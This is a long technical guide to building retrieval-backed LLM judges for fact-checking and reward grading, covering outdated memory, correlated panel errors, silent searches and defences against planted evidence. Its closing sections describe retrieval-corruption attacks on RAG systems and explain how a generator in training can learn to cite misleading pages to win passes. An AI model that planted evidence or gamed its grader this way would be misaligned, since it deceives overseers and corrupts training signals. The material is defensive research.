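The system doesn't search when the judge is confident but wrong, which is when a knowledge conflict matters most. If the judge is sure that Alvarez runs the company, it marks the answer "Baker" wrong from memory and never retrieves the page that would have corrected the verdict.

In one such mistake from the paper, Qwen3-14B accepted Steve Carell as the voice of a surfer in *SpongeBob SquarePants* and called this "a well-documented fact". It reversed its verdict after the search results named Johnny Depp. The researchers could see the correction because they had run both steps on every answer. In normal use, a verdict that passed the first threshold would have stood.

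An overall error limit can hide these cases. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts from memory. In 50 of them, it confidently relies on outdated knowledge and is wrong every time. It gets 3% of the other 950 wrong, or 28.5 on average. The total is 78.5 errors, about 7.9%, which is under a 10% limit. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound for 79 errors in 1,000 is about 9.5%, also under the limit. The guarantee is correct, but it applies to the average over all verdicts, so it doesn't protect the 50 cases where the judge is always wrong. Badshah and colleagues did not measure conflict cases separately, so their results don't show how common this is.

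Old labels can hide the problem. Another of their examples asks which North African country has a plain green flag and gives Libya as the reference answer, but Libya replaced that flag in 2011. A judge with the same outdated knowledge would be marked correct during calibration, which would loosen its threshold.

The most direct remedy is to search whenever the answer could have changed, as it can for office-holders, prices, records, laws and software versions, however sure the judge is. The previous section's discount for age triggers these searches automatically if the system applies it before comparing the judge's confidence with the threshold. At the turnover rate assumed there, a judge that was 98% sure of Alvarez at its training cutoff would be only 55% sure two years later, so it would search.

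The number of extra searches may be modest. At the 20% limit, Qwen3-14B settled 45% of TriviaQA answers from memory, but the 4-billion-parameter judge settled only 9%, and all four judges relied mainly on search for the harder benchmarks. Recognising which answers depend on a changeable fact is a bigger difficulty. Phukan and colleagues found that models often fail to do this when a request doesn't mention the fact directly, so a designer should define "changeable" broadly.

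Calibrating separately on conflict cases would also expose the problem. If the judge is wrong on all 50, no threshold will satisfy the limit for that group, and every such case will go to search. But the system can't identify a conflict until it has searched, so it has to group cases by features known beforehand, such as the type of fact and how long ago training ended. Each group also needs enough labelled answers of its own, which for a 10% limit means at least 29 accepted verdicts without a mistake.

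Finally, a designer can search on a random sample of the confident verdicts and count how many change. In the invented example, a sample of 100 would include about five of the outdated cases, and the chance of missing all of them is about 0.6%. The calibration run already produces both verdicts for every answer, so the first comparison needs no extra searches. A changed verdict isn't proof that the memory was wrong, because the page may be wrong instead. But if most of the changes involve one type of fact and prove correct on inspection, the judge should stop answering from memory on that type.

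### Several judges can share the same mistake

Another way to measure confidence is to ask several judges and give a verdict only when they agree. This fails if they tend to be wrong about the same things. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested this with three judges of 7 to 12 billion parameters from different developers. It took true statements with supporting evidence and made false versions by altering a number or swapping a name.

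Among false claims that GPT-4o could detect without a reference, the three judges unanimously accepted 15.9% of those with altered numbers and 3.1% of those with swapped names. If they had made their mistakes independently, the rates would have been about 5% and 0.2%. Their agreement was therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judges would have been.

The next table shows what happened to the claims with altered numbers under four policies.

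| Policy | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote from memory | 42.7% | 58.1% |
| Check against a reference when the judges disagree | 20.1% | 76.2% |
| Check every claim that the majority accepts | 0% | 58.1% |
| Check every claim | 0% | 100% |

Checking only the claims the judges disagreed on left every unanimous mistake in place. A single judge that is confident has the same problem, because it never searches. Checking every accepted claim removed the false acceptances, including those with swapped names. This took about half as many reference checks as checking every claim in the first test, and 62% fewer in the second.

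These are best-case figures, because the references were trustworthy and directly contradicted the altered claims. On scientific claims, using a deliberately crude search tool to check the claims the majority accepted still cut false acceptances from 21.1% to about 2%. But the share of true claims accepted fell from 59.5% to about 30%, because the tool often failed to find the supporting passage. Larger judges also accepted false claims, and a panel with models of up to 72 billion parameters unanimously accepted 21 of 190 false scientific claims.

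Zhou and Lin also propose a test for deciding when a panel needs this checking. It measures how often the judges miss the same errors on labelled claims, and turns the checks on if the overlap is too large. The result goes out of date when the claims change. One panel passed the test on one kind of false claim, then accepted 42.9% of claims with altered numbers when these replaced the original claims. Repeating the test with newly labelled claims detected the change, but the researchers offer no formal guarantee and don't show that any panel is safe to trust on natural claims.

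Checking only accepted claims also works badly when the judges' knowledge is outdated. Suppose the correct answer has changed from "Alvarez" to "Baker", but all three judges still treat "Alvarez" as correct. They accept "Alvarez", which the check then refutes, and they reject "Baker", which the system never checks. The system fails both, so all eight answers in a training group would get the same grade and the generator would learn nothing. For facts that can change, the system needs to check rejected claims too.

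### When the evidence supports both sides

Searching more won't help if the judge already has the relevant evidence and it points both ways. Judges often take a side on such claims instead of answering "conflicting evidence". In Xu's tests on AVeriTeC, the rate was 18.7% for a panel of three judges and 21.3% to 48.0% for four newer judges working alone.

The instructions strongly favoured the right label, "conflicting". They described when to use it, told the judges not to label a conflicting case "refuted", and gave three examples that all ended in "conflicting". When Xu replaced these instructions with a short list of the four labels, the newer judges gave one-sided verdicts on 59% to 64% of the claims. Clear instructions therefore help, but much of the problem remains.

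Some of the judges could identify evidence on both sides when asked. In a fresh conversation, Xu gave each judge the same claim and evidence and asked whether the evidence contained both support and refutation, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. Both rarely answered yes when the evidence really was one-sided. The other two judges failed a check on whether the question measured recognition reliably, so their answers are weak evidence. An answer in a separate conversation doesn't prove that the judge had detected the conflict when it gave its verdict. But Xu also had the judges list the evidence on each side and then grade the claim with that list available. GPT-5.6 Terra still gave 27 one-sided verdicts, and in 18 of those cases its own list included opposing evidence.

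A confidence threshold strict enough to remove these errors would also remove many correct verdicts, because the panel's average confidence was 0.90 when it wrongly took a side and 0.93 when it correctly took one. Xu also tried measuring one model's confidence by the probability of the verdict word, as Badshah and colleagues do, but that probability was always at least 0.99998. The model had written its reasoning first, so the verdict was already decided by the time it reached that word. Badshah and colleagues ask for the verdict before the explanation, which may be why the measure was informative in their system.

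Two remedies reduced the errors at some cost:

- *Let one judge block the verdict.* In nearly half of the panel's mistakes, two judges had outvoted a third that declined to take a side. Giving a one-sided verdict only if no judge said "conflicting" cut the error from 18.7% to 10.0%, but accuracy on claims that really were one-sided fell from 78% to 67%.
- *List the evidence on each side first.* This reduced one-sided verdicts by 8 to 11 points for three of the four newer judges. GPT-5.6 Terra also became more likely to see conflict where there was none, with false "conflicting" verdicts rising from 9% to 20%.

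All these rates depend on AVeriTeC's labels, which may not be reliable for this category. Xu had two people relabel 20 of the claims. They agreed on only 10, and there was no claim that both thought should remain "conflicting". Some of the judges' apparent errors may therefore be defensible readings of unclear claims. Xu did not complete the larger review that might have settled this. The experiments also used evidence that annotators had collected, so they don't show how often a judge with its own search tool would face such conflicts.

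### Rules that cancel a verdict

A program can also check the judge's verdict and replace it with "not enough evidence" if the judge hasn't shown adequate grounds. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues tested four such rules on 293 claims with a 9-billion-parameter judge (*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, 2026). They gave the judge small collections that contained the annotators' evidence, so that searches would rarely fail.

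| A verdict stands only if | Cancelled | Had been right | Became right | Wrong either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge marked at least one passage as pointing the same way, with confidence of 0.6 or more | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| For "supported", the judge reported that the evidence covers the whole claim | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Conflicting evidence" is used when, and only when, passages point both ways | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
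| For claims about what somebody said, a second check confirms the speaker, statement and time | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

The rules cancelled 24 verdicts, ten of which had been right, and produced the right label in only five cases. On AVeriTeC, the number of correct verdicts fell from 71 to 65 out of 100. The rule about quoted statements caused most of the new errors, partly because it matched particular words. For example, it triggered a review of the claim that "35% of revenue goes to states" because it treated "states" as a verb of speech.

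Other cancelled verdicts contained an error that the rules could have corrected. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge found the passage that refuted it and correctly explained why the claim was false, but entered the verdict "supported". The first rule detected the mismatch but could only change the verdict to "not enough evidence". In all five cases of this kind, the judge's markings on the passages implied the right verdict. Sending such a case back to the judge, or taking the verdict from the markings, would have been better than withholding it.

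The final verdict was "not enough evidence" for 34 claims that should have been "supported" or "refuted", although the judge had the annotators' complete evidence for 33 of them. The rules had cancelled the judge's verdict on 18 of those 33, and the judge had withheld a verdict on the other 15. In four cases, the evidence traced the claim to a satirical or invented news report, and the judge treated this as insufficient to show whether the event had happened. That is arguably just a stricter standard of proof than the annotators'. A withheld verdict therefore doesn't show that evidence is missing, and searching again is often the wrong response. More elaborate search methods made two to nine times as many model calls without consistently improving accuracy.

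The researchers had used the same claims to develop the system, and repeating an identical run changed 20 of the 293 verdicts, so small differences mean little. The wider pattern recurred when ten judges, the largest with 122 billion parameters, read identical evidence under the three rules other than the one for quoted statements. The rules cancelled 57 correct verdicts and corrected 22 wrong ones. One judge ended up with four more correct verdicts. Another ended up with fifteen fewer, mainly because it tended to report low coverage even when its verdict was right. A designer should therefore test the rules on labelled answers with the judge that will be used, record each verdict before and after every rule, and keep only the rules that help that judge.

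## Decide what it means when the search finds nothing

In case (c) of the running example, the generator answers "Baker" and the search returns nothing about who heads the company. There are three possible reasons:

- Baker isn't the head, so there is nothing to find.
- Baker is the head, but nobody has published the fact where the search can reach it.
- A page naming Baker exists and the search missed it.

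An empty search result looks the same for every kind of claim, but the judge should count it more heavily against a claim when searches usually find support for true claims of that kind.

### What missing support does to the probability

Bayes' rule applies to missing support as it does to a retrieved page, except that the likelihood ratio is now the chance of finding no support if the claim is true, divided by the chance of finding none if it is false. A judge that is 70% sure of Baker starts with odds of 7 to 3.

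| Kind of matter | No support found, if true | No support found, if false | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well documented, such as the head of a large listed company | 10% | 95% | 0.70 to 2.85 | 0.20 |
| Obscure, such as the head of a small family firm | 80% | 98% | 5.60 to 2.94 | 0.66 |

If the search finds nothing, the judge should lean towards rejecting the answer about the listed company but hardly change its assessment of the one about the family firm.

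The 10% covers both unpublished facts and pages that the search missed. It would be about right if 2% of true claims were unpublished and the search missed 8% of the rest. If a worse tool missed half of the published ones, the 10% would rise to 51%, and the probability that the claim is true would fall only to about 0.55. If the tool had crashed, it would find nothing whether or not the claim was true, so the probability would stay at 0.7.

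These figures count every search that found no support, including those that found a page contradicting the claim. Finding nothing at all is weaker evidence against a claim. Suppose that, on well-documented matters, the search finds a contradiction for 75% of false claims and 2% of true ones. That leaves 20% of false claims and 8% of true ones for which it finds nothing, and such a result lowers the probability that the claim is true only from 0.7 to 0.48. If a search finds neither Baker nor Alvarez at the head of a large listed company, the judge should suspect a problem with the search.

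### Why searches come back empty

A designer can find out how a search fails by using questions whose answers and source pages are already known. Hu and colleagues did this for wrong answers to their fast-changing questions, with a procedure that separates poor queries from missing pages:

1. Check whether the results include the pages known to contain the answer.
2. If they don't, check whether other retrieved pages contain the same facts.
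3. If those don't either, have a model read the queries. If the queries asked for the right entity, date and fact, the search tool failed to return the page. Otherwise the queries were at fault.

At least one of these faults appeared in 27.8% of GPT-5.4's failures and 23.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Mistakes after retrieval appeared in 88.9% and 100%, respectively, so some failures involved both kinds of mistake. Human reviewers mostly agreed with the procedure's labels. However, step 3 only checks whether the queries look sensible, and nobody ran better ones to see whether they would have found the page.

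Rewording helps if the query was poor, but the judge needs a different search tool if the current one doesn't cover the page. GPT-5.4 scored 70.1% with OpenAI's own search but only 41.0% with Tavily and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo, both below the 48.6% it scored without search.

Sometimes a search fails because the page isn't in the collection, so no query could retrieve it. Pavlíček and colleagues looked for the web pages that fact-checkers had cited for 99 real claims. The stored collections contained all the cited pages for only 39 of those claims, and at least one cited page for 66.

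*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out that a search tool can't report these failures because it can't detect what it missed. Models also tend to treat an empty result as information. Database lookups are easier to handle. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends labelling each lookup as resolved, empty, failed or stale, so that a timeout is never treated as a "no". An empty lookup may count as a "no" only if the source covers the matter.

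### When an empty result justifies a "no"

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) makes that condition precise by requiring that the source be complete and cover everything the question asks about. Suppose the question is whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title, and the judge sees a list of titles without the phrase. If the list is the official index of the whole conference, the answer is no. If it is the top 20 results of a keyword search, or a complete index of the main track only, the answer is unknown.

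They tested three fairly small models on 2,500 pairs of examples. The two examples in each pair had the same question and listed facts and differed only in coverage. With a plain prompt, Qwen3.5-9B wrongly answered "no" on 37% of the examples where the answer was unknown, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 41% and Gemma-4-12B on 76%. Explaining the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning cut these rates to 28%, 12% and 25%. Telling the models to answer "unknown" when in doubt reduced unjustified "no" answers but also made the models miss more justified ones. Compared with the explained rule alone, Qwen's unjustified "no" answers fell from 27% to 13%, but the share of justified ones it missed rose from 13% to 31%.

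The models did worst when only the type of source implied that it was incomplete. Under the four main prompts, none of them recognised more than 28% of these cases. This is a bad sign for judges that search the web, because search results are incomplete and seldom labelled as such. When the models had to describe the evidence's coverage before answering, their errors also began most often in that description. A designer usually knows which sources are complete and for what, so it seems better to give the judge this information than to let it guess.

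Checking one source may not be enough either. *GroundEval* (2026) tests software agents with questions such as whether anyone wrote a report after a certain incident. If the correct answer is "no", the agent must give that answer and must also have looked in all the places where the report should have been.

### Three rules for a silent search

A judge that doesn't withhold its verdict needs a rule for grading claims about which the evidence is silent. Three simple ones are:

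- *Unsupported means wrong.* The judge passes a claim only if it finds support.
- *Only contradiction means wrong.* The judge passes a claim unless it finds evidence against it.
- *Fall back on memory.* The judge follows the evidence if there is any, and otherwise grades from memory.

The next table compares their errors, using the invented rates above and assuming that, on obscure matters, the search finds a contradiction for 8% of false claims and 1% of true ones. The judge's memory is right 75% of the time on well-documented matters and 60% on obscure ones.

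| Rule | Well documented: right answers failed | Well documented: wrong answers passed | Obscure: right answers failed | Obscure: wrong answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported means wrong | 10% | 5% | 80% | 2% |
| Only contradiction means wrong | 2% | 25% | 1% | 92% |
| Fall back on memory | 4% | 10% | 33% | 38% |

All three policies are tolerable on well-documented matters. On obscure ones, treating unsupported claims as wrong fails most right answers, and penalising only contradicted claims passes nearly everything. If 70% of the obscure claims are true, penalising only contradicted claims produces the fewest mistakes, about 28 per 100 claims, compared with 34 for relying on the judge's memory and 57 for failing unsupported claims. If only half are true, relying on memory produces the fewest. In training, the generator can change the proportion of true claims, for instance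 by adding obscure details that no page contradicts.

If the standard is support by supplied documents, failing unsupported claims is simply correct. The difficulty arises when the standard is truth.

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) instructed their judge never to count missing evidence as refutation. GPT-5-mini had written about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, and the judge, a smaller model called GPT-4.1-nano, checked claims from a sample of them against Wikipedia. To refute the claim that a school opened in 1920, for example, the evidence must contain something incompatible, such as a founding date of 1850. A page that gives only the school's location leaves the claim unsettled.

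Without this rule, according to the paper, a naive judge confuses "evidence does not mention X" with "evidence refutes X" and so labels too many claims false. The paper's judge sometimes made this mistake even with the rule. A program searched the explanations of its "refuted" verdicts for phrases such as "does not mention" and changed 2.3% of those verdicts to "insufficient".

In these results, the score depends heavily on how unsettled claims are counted. For subjects one link from the starting article, Wikipedia supported 94% of the claims, contradicted 2% and left 4% unsettled. For the more obscure subjects six links away, it supported 56%, contradicted 1% and left 43% unsettled. The score therefore falls from 94% to 56% if unsettled claims count as wrong, but only from 97.9% to 96.5% if they are ignored.

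Saeed and Razniewski's figures don't establish their conclusion that GPT-5-mini wasn't making more false claims about obscure subjects and that Wikipedia just couldn't confirm the model's true ones. Under their rule, a claim counts as false only if a page contradicts it. That seldom happens on obscure subjects, so the measured false rate would stay low whether or not the model made more false claims. If the judge's verdicts are right, the share of true claims six links out could be anywhere from 56% to 99%. Smith and colleagues' finding that models cite real references much less reliably on rare topics suggests that the share is well below 99%.

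### Using memory when the search is silent

Whether memory is a good fallback depends on the subject. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked five open models to judge claims without giving them any evidence. If true and false claims count equally, their figures imply accuracies of about 74% to 78% on climate claims, but only 56% to 59% on HOVER and 60% to 63% on FEVEROUS, two sets of claims that rely on Wikipedia. Guessing would score 50%. The models are small or old, so a designer should measure the current judge on each subject.

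Judges sometimes answer from memory when they shouldn't. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), two judges received 300 claims with evidence that belonged to other claims. The 9-billion-parameter judge reached a verdict on 43 claims, and 27 of those verdicts were correct. The 27-billion-parameter judge reached a verdict on 21, and 17 were correct. Under the document standard, all of these verdicts were mistakes, including the correct ones. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) proposes training judges on the same claims with and without their evidence, to teach them to withhold a verdict when the evidence is missing.

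Conversely, an unsuccessful search can displace a correct memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) let models search as usual but removed every page that supported the right answer. Every model did worse than when it answered without searching. A judge meant to fall back on memory should therefore record its verdict from memory before it searches, in a separate conversation as in the swapped-reference test.

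A designer who can estimate the rates doesn't need any of the three rules, because the odds calculation already accounts for both the judge's memory and the search finding nothing.

### A silent record can displace other evidence

Some judges also receive a record to check answers against, such as a list of which regulations have replaced which. These lists often have gaps. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether a judge notices an outdated citation when the list omits the replacement.

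They used internet standards, whose publisher keeps an index of which documents have replaced others, and drew 48 replacements from it. Each question asked which document specified something on a given date. For each replacement, they wrote one wrong answer and three right ones as controls:

| The answer cites | Correct? | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The old document, after its replacement | No | Whether the judge notices the replacement |
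| The new document | Yes | Whether the judge accepts the current document |
| The old document, before its replacement | Yes | Whether the judge objects to old documents whatever the date |
| A different old document that a newer one updated but didn't replace | Yes | Whether the judge objects to any document with a newer relative |

In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B rejected 42 of the 48 wrong answers, but it also rejected 43 of the 48 controls, which cited the same documents before the documents were replaced. Without the controls, the model would have looked good at detecting wrong answers.

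In the main experiment, the judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but no sentence saying that one had replaced the other. It could also receive a line from the record giving the cited document's status. A wrong answer counted as caught only if the judge gave replacement as the reason. With a complete record, the four judges each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 wrong answers, but a simple lookup program would have caught them all.

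The researchers then deleted a random half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced documents as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 wrong answers each judge caught.

| Judge | Texts only | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | "In force", labelled an unverified note | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
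| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Adding the record made every judge worse. Gemini went from 23 catches to 1, although it had the same two texts. For two of the 24 documents, the newer document's title stated that the old one was now historic, and Gemini still missed both. Of the judges' 77 misses with the "in force" line, 75 were passes with no objection.

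Replacing the false words "in force" with the true statement "no replacement recorded" restored few of the lost catches, so the false wording wasn't the main problem. The drop recurred with a second random set of deletions, half of which were also in the first. Gemini fell from 22 catches to 4, GPT-5.5 from 24 to 10, Claude from 19 to 12 and Gemma from 17 to 0.

Labelling the record as unverified or incomplete restored most of the lost catches for three judges, though Claude's recovery wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It did little for Gemma. False alarms also returned. Gemini and GPT-5.5 never mistook an updated document for a replaced one with the plain "in force" line, but with the warning they did so 6 and 8 times out of 48, the same counts as with the texts alone. Claude's false alarms rose from 4 to 7 with the warning and to 9 with the unverified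 label. The judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, without weighing one against the other.

Perhaps the judges detected the conflict but had no way to report it. Shah and colleagues tested this by adding "the record and the evidence disagree" to the list of reasons a judge could select. Gemini selected it for 14 of the 24 documents, Gemma for three, GPT-5.5 for two and Claude for none. The option is easy to add, but most of these judges rarely or never used it.

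It was not unreasonable for the judges to trust the record, since nothing in the plain version suggested that it had gaps. But they needed to know what share of replacements it omits. By Bayes' rule, if a record never lists a replacement that didn't happen, finding none listed multiplies the odds of replacement by that share. Suppose the texts alone make it 9 to 1 that the cited document has been replaced. If the record omits one replacement in a hundred, finding none listed cuts the odds to 0.09 to 1, and the judge should pass the answer. If it omits half, as in the experiment, the odds are still 4.5 to 1, and the judge should fail it. A designer can estimate the share by looking up a sample of known replacements in the record, ideally including recent ones, which a real record is more likely to lack.

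It would probably also help if the judge assessed the texts before seeing the record and a program combined the two results. Shah and colleagues didn't test this, and whether it helps depends on how much the texts reveal. In their experiment, Gemma caught 29 of the 33 replacements whose titles were nearly identical to the original's, but only 2 of the 15 with different titles. Every updated document that a judge wrongly flagged also had a title close to its successor's. A contract amendment may look nothing like the contract it changes, so the texts could be less helpful for contracts.

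The same thing could happen with Alvarez and Baker. A judge might find a press release announcing Baker's appointment and a company register that doesn't yet list it. If the judge treats the missing entry as decisive, it will mark the right answer wrong even though it has read the evidence for it.

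## Protect the verdict from planted evidence

In case (d) of the running example, Alvarez still runs the company and somebody has planted a page naming Baker instead. The methods for weighing sources were designed for accidental errors, which seldom agree with one another and have no special connection to the question. People who plant evidence can publish several pages that agree, imitate a reliable source and write for the exact question they expect the judge to look up, so agreement and relevance are much weaker signs of truth here.

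The odds calculation shows how much weaker. Suppose honest pages are right 80% of the time, independently of one another. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that one person planted every page the judge finds, all of them naming Baker whoever runs the company. If the judge finds *n* pages and all of them name Baker, the likelihood ratio is:

*(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8^n) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2^n)*

| Pages, all naming Baker | Odds multiply by, if nobody plants pages | Odds multiply by, with a 10% chance of planting |
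|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 64 | 5.2 |
| 10 | About a million | 2.0 |

Ten unanimous pages are weaker evidence than one, because ten honest pages with this error rate would all be right only about 11% of the time. The ratio also can't exceed 10, since its numerator is at most 1 and its denominator is at least 0.1. A judge that starts out 90% sure of Alvarez can therefore never become more than 53% sure of Baker by counting pages. The rates are invented, but for any chance *a* of such planting, agreement alone can't multiply the odds by more than 1/*a*.

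### Misinformation already reaches systems that search

Recent audits differ widely on how often chatbots repeat claims from Russian sources. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested chatbots on topics with little mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from sites directed by or aligned with the Kremlin 70% of the time and Mistral Large 71%, out of 128 answers each. The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one answer in six backed the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them.

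In a more encouraging test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). The chatbots did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse.

The choice of topics probably explains much of the difference. GDI looked for subjects on which a search finds few accurate pages to contradict the false ones. These systems were answering questions rather than grading, but a judge with a similar search tool would find many of the same pages. False pages would be most likely to mislead it on obscure subjects, where its memory is also weakest.

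### Grade each passage alone

When a judge reads all its passages together, one planted passage can change how it interprets the rest. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced a defence called RobustRAG that prevents this. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from retrieved text.) Adapted to a judge, its simplest version has three steps:

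1. Show the judge the claim with one passage at a time, and record a verdict for each.
2. Discard the verdicts of "not enough evidence".
3. Return the verdict with the most remaining votes.

A planted passage now controls one vote at most, so a designer can work out how many it would take to change the result. Suppose seven passages support a correct answer and two contradict it. Adding five false passages would produce a tie, and adding six would overturn the majority. But search tools usually return a fixed number of results, so a planted passage pushes another one out. Each false passage that replaces a supporting one cuts the lead by two votes, so three are enough to turn 7–2 into 4–5. The designer should plan for three, even though it would take five if the planted passages pushed out the two contradicting ones first.

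This gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on what the planted passages contain. Xiang and colleagues tested the method on 100 multiple-choice questions about recent news, with ten passages for each. Mistral-7B was right on 81% without an attack, and was guaranteed to be right on at least 71% with one planted passage. For short written answers, the guaranteed share was only 26% to 38%, because free text is harder to count as votes. A judge that picks from four verdicts is closer to the multiple-choice case. The method took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as reading all the passages together.

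The guarantee covers only the result of the vote, which can still be wrong. If most of the honest pages are out of date, the vote still produces the old answer, "Alvarez". The vote also counts only passages that address the claim, so if a search returns ten pages and only three mention the company's head, two planted pages among those three are a majority. A judge that reads passages separately also can't combine them. If one page reports that the deputy took over in March and another that Baker was the deputy, neither page alone supports "Baker". Grouping the passages helps but leaves fewer votes. Ten passages in pairs make five votes, and one planted passage can corrupt a pair's vote.

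*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) is meant to recover some of what is lost when the model reads each document separately. It gets an answer from each document alone, finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, and then has the model read that set together. If two sets are equally large, it picks the one with higher-ranked search results. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with ten documents. In the attack columns, one of the ten is malicious.

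| Defence | Recent news: no attack | Malicious document ranked first | Ranked last | Search queries: no attack | Malicious document ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 49% | 64% | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

When there was no attack, ReliabilityRAG reduced performance by almost nothing, whereas RobustRAG reduced it by about six points. ReliabilityRAG's formal guarantee requires that at most a fifth of the documents are malicious, that there are many documents, and that the system rarely misjudges whether two answers conflict. Preferring higher-ranked documents also assumes that a high rank is hard to obtain. Xiang and colleagues reject that assumption and treat both rankings and dates as open to manipulation, so a judge would be unwise to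 let rank settle a close verdict.

In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compare small subsets of the passages numerically and choose one that lies close to the majority of the others, which avoids running the model once per passage. The method requires more than half of the subsets to be free of planted text. With ten passages taken in pairs, two planted passages leave 28 of the 45 pairs clean, but three leave only 21, less than half. With a fifth of the passages planted, the system was 71% accurate on one dataset and gave the attacker's answer 1% of the time. They also prove a limit on how far planted passages can shift the numerical summary of the evidence, but a limit on wrong verdicts would be more useful to a judge.

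### When the planted pages are the majority

All these defences rely on honest passages outnumbering planted ones, and can make matters worse when they don't. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them with three and then five planted passages, using a pool of ten retrieved passages. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, GPT-4o with no defence gave the attacker's answer 32% of the time with three planted passages and 30% with five. ReliabilityRAG cut the first figure to 16% but raised the second to 46%, presumably because it sometimes kept the planted passages and discarded the honest ones. With five planted passages, it did worse than no defence on two of the three datasets.

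GuardRAG instead treats unusually close agreement as a warning, much as the opening calculation suggests. It removes near-identical passages, groups the rest by meaning, and deletes the most suspicious group of three or more passages. Groups are suspicious when they are large, tightly clustered and very relevant to the question. With this defence, attacks on GPT-4o on HotpotQA succeeded 6% of the time with three planted passages and 8% with five. In a separate test with an older model, attackers who knew how the defence worked succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 77% without it.

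Honest sources often agree closely too. When Jiao and colleagues filled the results with paraphrases of correct passages, accuracy fell from 90% to 72% because GuardRAG deleted many of the paraphrases. News of a real appointment would look similar, since a dozen outlets may reword one press release. If the judge deleted those articles, it could lose the only evidence that Baker had taken over.

Counting the group as a single source seems safer than deleting it. The same applies to pages from one publisher. If the six added passages in the earlier example come from only two sites and each site gets one vote, the count is 7–4 instead of 7–8, assuming the other passages all have different publishers. The drawback is that a newspaper with three separately reported articles also gets only one vote. A limit per site doesn't help if the six passages are on six seemingly unrelated sites, so it has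 to be combined with some judgement of who the publishers are.

### Weight passages by where they come from

In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) tested a simple defense on ten questions and 120 health documents, ten of them deliberately misleading. They multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a fixed weight for its type of source, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work to 0.40 for user-generated text and 0.30 for AI-generated text.

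The share of relevant documents among the top five results rose from 0.48 to 0.72. But the share of misleading ones fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 16 documents to 14 across all ten questions. It fell on four questions, stayed the same on four and rose on two. The test also favoured the method, because the misleading documents carried accurate labels that gave them low weights. The researchers note that a false label would defeat the method. Weights should therefore depend on something the page's author can't simply write, such as a publisher identity the system has confirmed and the publisher's record on checked statements.

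An ordinary program should apply the reliability weights, as with the odds calculation, because showing the model a label has little effect. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), six models adopted plausible false answers from altered search results 75.4% of the time on average. Labelling the results as low in reliability and telling the models to consider the label reduced this only to 70.3%. Naming a source such as Reuters or Reddit reduced it to between 71% and 72%, with little difference between the sources.

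### Keep the generator from choosing the evidence

The generator, like outsiders, can influence what the judge reads. If the judge opens the pages that an answer cites, the generator has chosen part of the evidence for its own answer. Training reinforces whatever earns a pass, so the generator can learn to cite pages that mislead the judge without intending to deceive it.

Suppose all eight answers in a training group wrongly name Baker, but two cite a mistaken page that convinces the judge. Those two pass and the other six fail, so training makes the two more likely. Since every answer made the same false claim, the update mainly rewards the choice of citation. If the judge had graded all eight against the same pages, they would have received the same grade, and the group would have provided no learning signal.

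The most direct protection is to collect the evidence before the generator answers. The system searches using the question alone, stores the results and grades every answer against them. Feng and colleagues' grader searches this way, and Binary RAR, a reward scheme for training generators, checks answers against stored documents. Stored evidence makes grades comparable and lets people inspect the pages before training starts. But it goes out of date and may not cover details that an answer adds. If the stored results include a planted page, that page will affect every grade until someone removes it.

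Alternatively, the judge can run its own search after reading the answer, without using the generator's citations. This handles unexpected details and recent changes better, but it requires a search for each answer. The answer can still influence the results through the wording of the query. "Who heads the company?" is a safer query than "Baker appointed head of the company", which is more likely to return pages that name Baker.

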